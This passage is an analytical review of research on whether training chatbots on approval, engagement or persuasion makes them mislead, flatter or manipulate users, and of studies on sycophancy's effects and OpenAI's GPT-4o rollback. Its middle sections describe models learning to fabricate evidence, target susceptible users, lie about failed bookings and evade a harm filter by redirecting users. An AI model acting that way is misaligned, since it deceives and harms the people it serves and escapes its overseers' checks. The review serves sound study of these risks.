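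Companies could learn much more from the A/B tests they already run by asking users some weeks later whether they wish they had used the product less. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users given the old version are still active after a month, and 2 of those 10 wish they had used it less. With the new version, 13 are still active and 5 wish they had used it less. Retention has risen by 30%, but the number of returning users without regrets is still 8. If only 2 of the 13 had regrets, the same rise would be good evidence that the new version is more useful.

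Behavioral data can supplement these answers, since people may not notice or admit a compulsion. A company could count how often users say goodbye and then keep chatting, or delete the app and reinstall it within days. It could also offer a daily time limit to a random half of each group. If users of the new version choose the limit more often and then override it, they are probably returning against their own intentions. Paying a random group to stop for a month would show whether people miss something useful or are better off without it, as long as the researchers wait for any initial discomfort to pass.

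Developers could also train a model on the user's reaction after the conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) rewards a model according to how well that reaction fits the dialogue's goal. This is closer to measuring usefulness than counting messages is, as long as the goal is the user's own, but the same method trains the model to persuade if the company chooses the goal.

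## Does training on human approval teach models to persuade and manipulate?

A model can learn to persuade even if no developer chose persuasion as a goal. People tend to approve of replies that sound right, so training on approval rewards a confident tone and invented evidence as well as correct answers. Three experiments have tested what models learn this way. In the first, human evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the training, though critics later found serious faults in part of the setup. In the second, a model learned to encourage harmful plans among the few simulated users who rewarded this behavior, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. In the third, models trained to win over simulated buyers, voters and readers often, but not always, made more misleading claims afterwards.

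Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Not all of this persuasion is manipulation, since a clearer argument for a true answer also persuades people.

### Wrong answers that sound right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

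For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

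Real people then judged the answers. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
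|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. After training on Arena votes, evaluators accepted about 70% of wrong answers, up from 47%. With the other reading reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

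The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The programs had become harder to read, so the students had to rely on those tests. In one example, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its mistake was easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated better evidence. One evaluator said they agreed with it because of statistics it had invented.

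### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but came to question it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they ran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The cause appeared to be missing text. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

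In these conditions, the model had little chance to learn the right answer and the reward model had little chance to identify it, so there was almost nothing left to reward except a more convincing argument. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But the original paper doesn't mention the cuts, and the judges in the earlier work had other help.

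The critics then gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step before answering. With these changes, training with the reward model based on Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't support so strong a claim. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say this run showed no "reward hacking" because they define that as the reward rising while accuracy falls. But a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

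The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problems. The critics do accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Carroll, helped lead the second of the three experiments.

The evidence supports a narrower finding, that training on approval improves the argument instead of the answer when the model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize one. This matters for chatbots because people often ask about medicine or law when they can't check the reply. But when the model can find the right answer, the same kind of training can make it more accurate. The size of the effect in the table is weak evidence of how often either happens in a commercial product.

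### Training on simulated users

Hired evaluators try to judge whether an answer is correct, but ordinary users may reward what they enjoy hearing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users.

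A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chat model on both groups with KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of side-by-side comparisons. Then they collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

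| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the risks |
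| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved almost faultlessly in most of these settings, but within a few rounds it began giving harmful replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. The same training produced harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

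The researchers designed the simulated users to reward these things, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. Some of the assumptions are also odd, such as a booking tool that always fails and users who have a good time after taking the risky step. But the booking case doesn't depend on unusual users, because anyone who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it worked.

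### How the model singled out susceptible users

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not approve of a chatbot encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into a susceptible minority, who rewarded such encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded good advice. A short profile at the start of each conversation described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to behave properly with almost everyone else.

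The reason is easiest to see from the reward. Suppose harmful encouragement gains *g* points with a susceptible user and loses *l* points with anyone else. If the model's information implies a probability *p* that the user is susceptible, encouragement raises the expected reward when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or equally p > l / (g + l)

If the gain and the loss are the same size, encouragement yields a net gain on average only if *p* exceeds one half. With no information about the user, *p* is only 2%. But the profile might contain a cue that 90% of susceptible users share and only 1% of the others do. Among users with that cue, the susceptible share is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%, so encouragement yields a net gain. If 10% of the others had the cue, the share would fall to about 16% and encouragement would yield a net loss, so the quality of the cue matters more than the size of the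 group.

Selecting the extremes also gives a small group more weight. Two in every hundred conversations involve a susceptible user, but only about six in a hundred count as thumbs-up. If the susceptible users are all pleased enough to be among those six, they supply nearly a third of the positive examples. Real feedback could be skewed in a similar way, since the few users who leave hearts or thumbs-up may not resemble everyone else.

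Writing "gullible" in a profile makes susceptible users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. Any visible detail that predicts the reward is therefore enough for targeting, even if it has nothing to do with what makes a person vulnerable. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

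In these further tests, half the users were susceptible. The tests don't show that faint cues would be enough for a model to find susceptible users when they make up only 2% of the population, which is harder and probably more realistic.

### Why the remedies and standard tests fell short

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, but this did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was under control.

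The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the bad replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to travel given the weather, which the judge was less likely to catch. Users would also be less likely to notice, because they would discover a false confirmation at the airport but might never learn that the booking tool had failed if they had been talked out of going.

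Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran a test for toxic language and sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' study. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of the therapy users had been susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. A test can't trigger behavior that depends on a cue missing from its prompts. Checking the model's replies to the kind of users it was trained on would work better, at least for open encouragement of harm, but only the developer has those conversations.

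The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before it replied. In these notes, the model almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and in many it was willing to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Such notes don't reliably reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so they may not be evidence of a plan to manipulate. The training may instead have taught the model to produce excuses for whatever had earned good ratings.

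### Winning buyers, voters and readers

Companies also use language models to write for audiences whose purchases, votes or attention they want. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

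GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or story, the model being trained wrote two messages and the audience picked one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the chosen message. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the reasons audience members gave.

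The next table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o then graded messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Fault that the grader looked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
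| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute ones. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. That rise is too large to be chance, but the increases in sales amount to about four pitches per model and could easily be chance. El and Zou graded the messages three times, which reduces the effect of an inconsistent grader but not the effect of chance on which messages each model wrote. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first comes from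 Llama with text feedback and the second from Qwen with the simpler method.

"Disinformation" here means only a number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source text. The grader flagged a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. It would also flag a true figure that the model took from elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The grader agreed with human labels on 16 to 18 of 20 examples for each type of fault.

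The invented numbers can't explain most of the models' success. On social media, Qwen's share of flagged posts rose by 3.1 points. Even if every extra flagged post had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, that would account for only about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. Livelier writing or a closer match to GPT-4o-mini's preferences may explain the rest. A developer could perhaps have kept most of the gain without the fabrications.

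El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The models again became more successful. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% in relative terms and populist language in speeches by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. So the type of harm depended on the simulated audience. Populist language, the most consistent result, isn't necessarily deceptive, since the grader looked for phrases such as "fight for the people".

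El and Zou checked the gains with real people by showing 49 pairs of sales texts to 38 participants. The trained Llama model's text won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to its result with simulated buyers. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each pair was judged about 19 times. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 between choices about the same pair would reduce the result from 3.8 standard errors above chance to about 2.3.

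The human check therefore gives fairly good evidence that success with simulated buyers can carry over to real ones, but almost no evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained texts would have contained a misrepresentation, and nobody asked whether participants preferred the misleading text or would still have wanted the product after learning the truth.

### What carries over to deployed chatbots?

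All three experiments used small models, and a larger one could be more or less manipulative. It might find cues and build arguments that a small model can't, but it can also earn approval honestly by answering more questions correctly. The critics' rerun of the reading task fits the second possibility, since the newer model learned to answer correctly once it had the full text.

Commercial developers also train on several reward signals at once and test the result, whereas these experiments relied mostly on one signal. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that using several signals doesn't always prevent flattery. But that model flattered users in general, and OpenAI doesn't say it singled out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues kept training until the ratings stopped rising, which puts more pressure on a model to win approval than a careful developer would apply. El and Zou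 trained each model only briefly, and most of the changes they measured were small.

Experiments with simulated users can overstate or understate the harm. Some real people surely reward encouragement they will later regret, but others check facts, get angry at a false booking confirmation, or tell friends that the chatbot is unreliable. Simulated conversations are also short. Williams and colleagues scored one or two turns at a time in their main experiments. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much. They could not test whether a model would learn to change a user's opinions over weeks to earn better ratings later.

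The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which models became more persuasive after training on whether they had convinced users. It makes a weaker claim about training on ordinary human feedback, which it says "may reward models for manipulating users". It also finds mixed evidence on personalization, which added about 3 percentage points to persuasion in some studies and little or nothing in others. These results give reason to doubt that a profile gives a chatbot great power over its user. But the susceptible users in the therapy setting already wanted to drink or gamble, so the model only had to work out who would welcome encouragement.

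The finding about targeting applies most directly to chatbots that remember their users and learn from their ratings. A paid annotator is usually anonymous to the model, so the model can learn only what pleases annotators on average. A stored profile gives the model much more information about a particular user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that commercial models already agree inappropriately more often when they have a user's profile, though the experiment doesn't show that training on user ratings caused this.

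## What do flattering and persuasive chatbots do to the people who use them?

In randomized experiments, people who talked to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel ended up more convinced they were right, and less willing to apologize, than people whose chatbot criticized them. They also rated the flattering chatbot higher. Other randomized experiments show that a chatbot instructed to persuade can change political opinions more than elite debaters can, though most of the change fades within months. The evidence on dependence and mental illness is weaker, consisting mainly of correlations, OpenAI's own estimates and news reports, none of which can establish how much harm chatbots cause.

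### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who behaved badly. The voters had ruled against the person each participant was playing, but participants didn't know that. They read an AI-written reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or sided with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their behavior.

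The table shows how much higher or lower the endorsed group scored than the criticized group, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
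| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Repair here means apologizing, acting to improve the situation or changing one's behavior. In letters to the other person, 75% of the criticized group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the endorsed group. Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more, by 6–9% in the first and third experiments. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

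The study compared praise with criticism, so it can't show how much each one affected people. A participant who had no conversation might have scored anywhere between the two groups. In the real conflicts, the researchers also had only one side of the story. Some of those participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. The claim that flattery distorts judgment is therefore better supported in the imagined conflicts, where strangers had already agreed on who was at fault.

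Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result still suggests that some of the gap in the table comes from criticism making people reconsider. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. If they are right, a chatbot would have to disagree openly, not just avoid flattery, to change a user's mind.

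### Why ratings favor the flattering chatbot

The effect on ratings is modest for any one person. In the live chats, people rated the endorsing chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical one's, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the endorsed group would rate their chatbot higher than a randomly chosen person from the criticized group would about 59% of the time. Coincidentally, when one Chatbot Arena reply was more validating than the other, it also won about 59% of the votes.

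In an A/B test with thousands of people, a gap of this size would be unmistakable. A developer comparing these two chatbots would see that the endorsing one scored higher on quality, trust and intention to return, and would probably release it. The dashboard wouldn't show the apologies that users didn't make. The people who would have received them took no part in the conversation and can't rate it.

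People might dislike being scolded without wanting flattery, so Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices. The other two got about 25% and 20%, judging by the published test statistic. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

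That is stronger evidence than the Arena data that people like validation, but the setting favored validation. All the conversations were about personal problems, and each lasted only three turns. The neutral chatbot may also have been less pleasant to talk to than an ordinary assistant, because a second model had edited its replies to remove anything validating.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

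OpenAI's remarks about short-term feedback suggest that users might enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested longer use by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

Participants did not tire of the sycophantic chatbot. They consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than users of the neutral chatbot did. Their sense that it understood them also grew over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier chats. This counts somewhat against the idea that a longer test would have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. But participants were paid for each session, and the chatbot may have been less gushing than the version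 OpenAI withdrew.

The effects on the rest of participants' lives were small. The sycophantic group's preference for taking personal problems to friends and family instead of the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 against 5.70), but they spent about as much time with other people. Of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, three showed no significant difference: how well participants felt other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above the average person.

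It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers tracked satisfaction in the weeks between the first and last surveys, and the group without a chatbot answered only those two surveys. The "more effortful" in the paper's title comes from another experiment, in which 592 people had a single conversation with a chatbot. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The researchers did not check how conversations with those people actually went.

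### Do warning labels protect users?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about flattery helps, as it should if flattery works because people mistake it for an honest opinion. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, a banner warning that it may "validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

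The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16–0.18 standard deviations and willingness to return to it by 0.11–0.15. Participants' belief that they were right fell by only 0.08–0.09, which could be due to chance, and their willingness to repair the conflict barely changed.

The third experiment by Cheng and colleagues used almost the same setup, so it gives a rough estimate of the effects the warnings had to counter. In that experiment, sycophancy raised moral trust by about 0.27 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by about 0.63. Measured against those increases, the warnings removed more than half of the extra trust but only about a seventh of the extra certainty. Even at the favorable end of the margin of error, they would have removed only about a third of the extra certainty.

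The title still overstates the result. The researchers had planned to call an effect negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Only one of the four estimates for the explicit warnings (two on belief in being right, two on willingness to make amends) meets that standard. At least the shorter warning could still have a useful effect on people's willingness to make amends. But the experiment does show that a banner doesn't make people as self-critical as an openly disapproving chatbot does.

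### What training for persuasion adds

Flattery mostly makes people surer of views they already hold. To test how well chatbots can change people's views, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

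The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. In the second, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Chai's app works the same way, except that its reward model predicts engagement.

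| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting replies raised the effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies to the same message vary less, which leaves little to choose from.

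The last row of the table is the most relevant to selection by user preference. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was not training GPT-4o for political persuasion. But the March version, probably the one it restored after the April update, was more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor of about the same size. The reported training on user choices might explain this, but so might many other changes OpenAI made in the seven months between them, and comparing only two versions can't separate their effects.

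Models were more persuasive mainly when they made more factual claims. Instructing them to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values, and raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 points with a basic prompt to 10.6. The same instructions also made some models less accurate. With them, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

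The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. A developer could therefore in principle check the facts and keep most of the persuasive effect, but would have no reason to if they measured only persuasion.

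Information about the user increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a finding by Matz and colleagues that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The models shifted opinions on British policy by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Random members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and could win up to £1,000.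 None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI average.

Speed and length seem to explain the lead. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had practiced against the AI. The humans were also at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared text or write while waiting for a reply. All conversations were between strangers, so a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive.

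In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21. The experiment measured real behavior, unlike most research on chatbots, but the stakes were very low.

Most of the change did not last. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants got a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but nobody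 has yet tested whether daily conversations, which regular chatbot users have, would renew the effect or add to it.

All these models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't measure what chatbots do in ordinary use. Tuning a model for votes could make it more persuasive even without flattery, because Chatbot Arena voters favor longer replies, which have room for more claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up, so users' ratings would do little to reduce inaccuracy.

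### Does heavy use cause dependence?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

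This result is somewhat reassuring about engaging voices, at least over a month. The trial couldn't test whether chatbots in general make people lonelier, because every group used one. It also didn't vary how flattering the chatbots were.

The more worrying results are correlations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less social contact, both in the trial and among ordinary customers. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the loneliness may have come first.

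The same paper reports that voice was associated with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration". That comparison is less trustworthy than the trial's main result because voice may change how long people talk, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can create a false difference or hide a real one.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024, including 1,743 of the heaviest users of its voice mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely than the other respondents to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group felt that way. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical. It also predates the GPT-4o updates of spring 2025.

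Even if heavy use doesn't cause dependence, the correlation between them matters when companies select a chatbot's traits. Someone who sends 100 messages a day adds as much to the message total as 50 people who send two each. A company that tunes a chatbot to raise that total gives extra weight to heavy users, among whom signs of dependence are most common. Counting returning users instead reduces this problem because each person counts once.

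### How common are serious crises?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for the New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Families have also sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Transcripts in such cases can show a chatbot endorsing a delusion or failing to send someone for help, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Nor can we use these cases to estimate how common such harm is, because journalists look for the people who came to harm.

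Ibrahim and colleagues write that a single conversation with sycophantic AI has made some people "more likely to engage in self-harm", but they cite a newspaper article about one teenager who had confided in ChatGPT at length.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000 and 150,000 people, respectively.

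These figures don't show how ChatGPT affects its users. Some people have psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many of them. Estimates of such rare events are also sensitive to small error rates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. It is just as possible that the method misses people, since someone in a crisis may never mention it to the chatbot.

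The randomized trials can't fill this gap because they are too small. At a rate of 0.07%, a trial with 981 people would include fewer than one such person in a typical week. OpenAI could compare the rates among users randomly assigned to different versions of a model. With a million people in each group, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean 300 more flagged users, far more than chance would produce. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for the April 2025 update.

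## Can developers select against flattery while competing for users?

Developers can train a model to flatter less, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Keeping such a model is harder when rivals are catching up and some customers miss the old one. Within days OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that users weren't connecting with the safer model. Test results from 2026 are mostly encouraging, but researchers disagree about what some of the tests measure.

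### What OpenAI changed after the rollback

After the failed update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" where it had no exact measure, and would explain the known limitations of even its smaller updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already developing sycophancy tests and sped up that work after the update. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's promise has changed any launch decision, since companies seldom announce the versions they reject.

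GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI says it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at noticing mental health problems and tailoring its advice to the condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over many messages. MIT researchers also found that it handled simulated crises much better, though it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. This evidence concerns users in distress, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to more ordinary requests, such as one for feedback on a mediocre business plan.

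### Pressure to win users back

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to relax some limits. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

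A team could meet that goal without flattery, since a faster app or a new feature could bring in 5% more people. But the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April had reportedly done well at bringing users back each day, so a team with such a target could again favor a flattering model.

In a December memo, Altman declared a "code red" over Google's progress. Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The memo also said that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

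Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement, but the quoted words don't go that far. The company could use the same signals differently, for instance by giving more weight to thumbs-down, which it says usually means something went wrong. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now enjoy the benefits. The memo is good evidence of what he wanted to improve, but not of how later models behaved.

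### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

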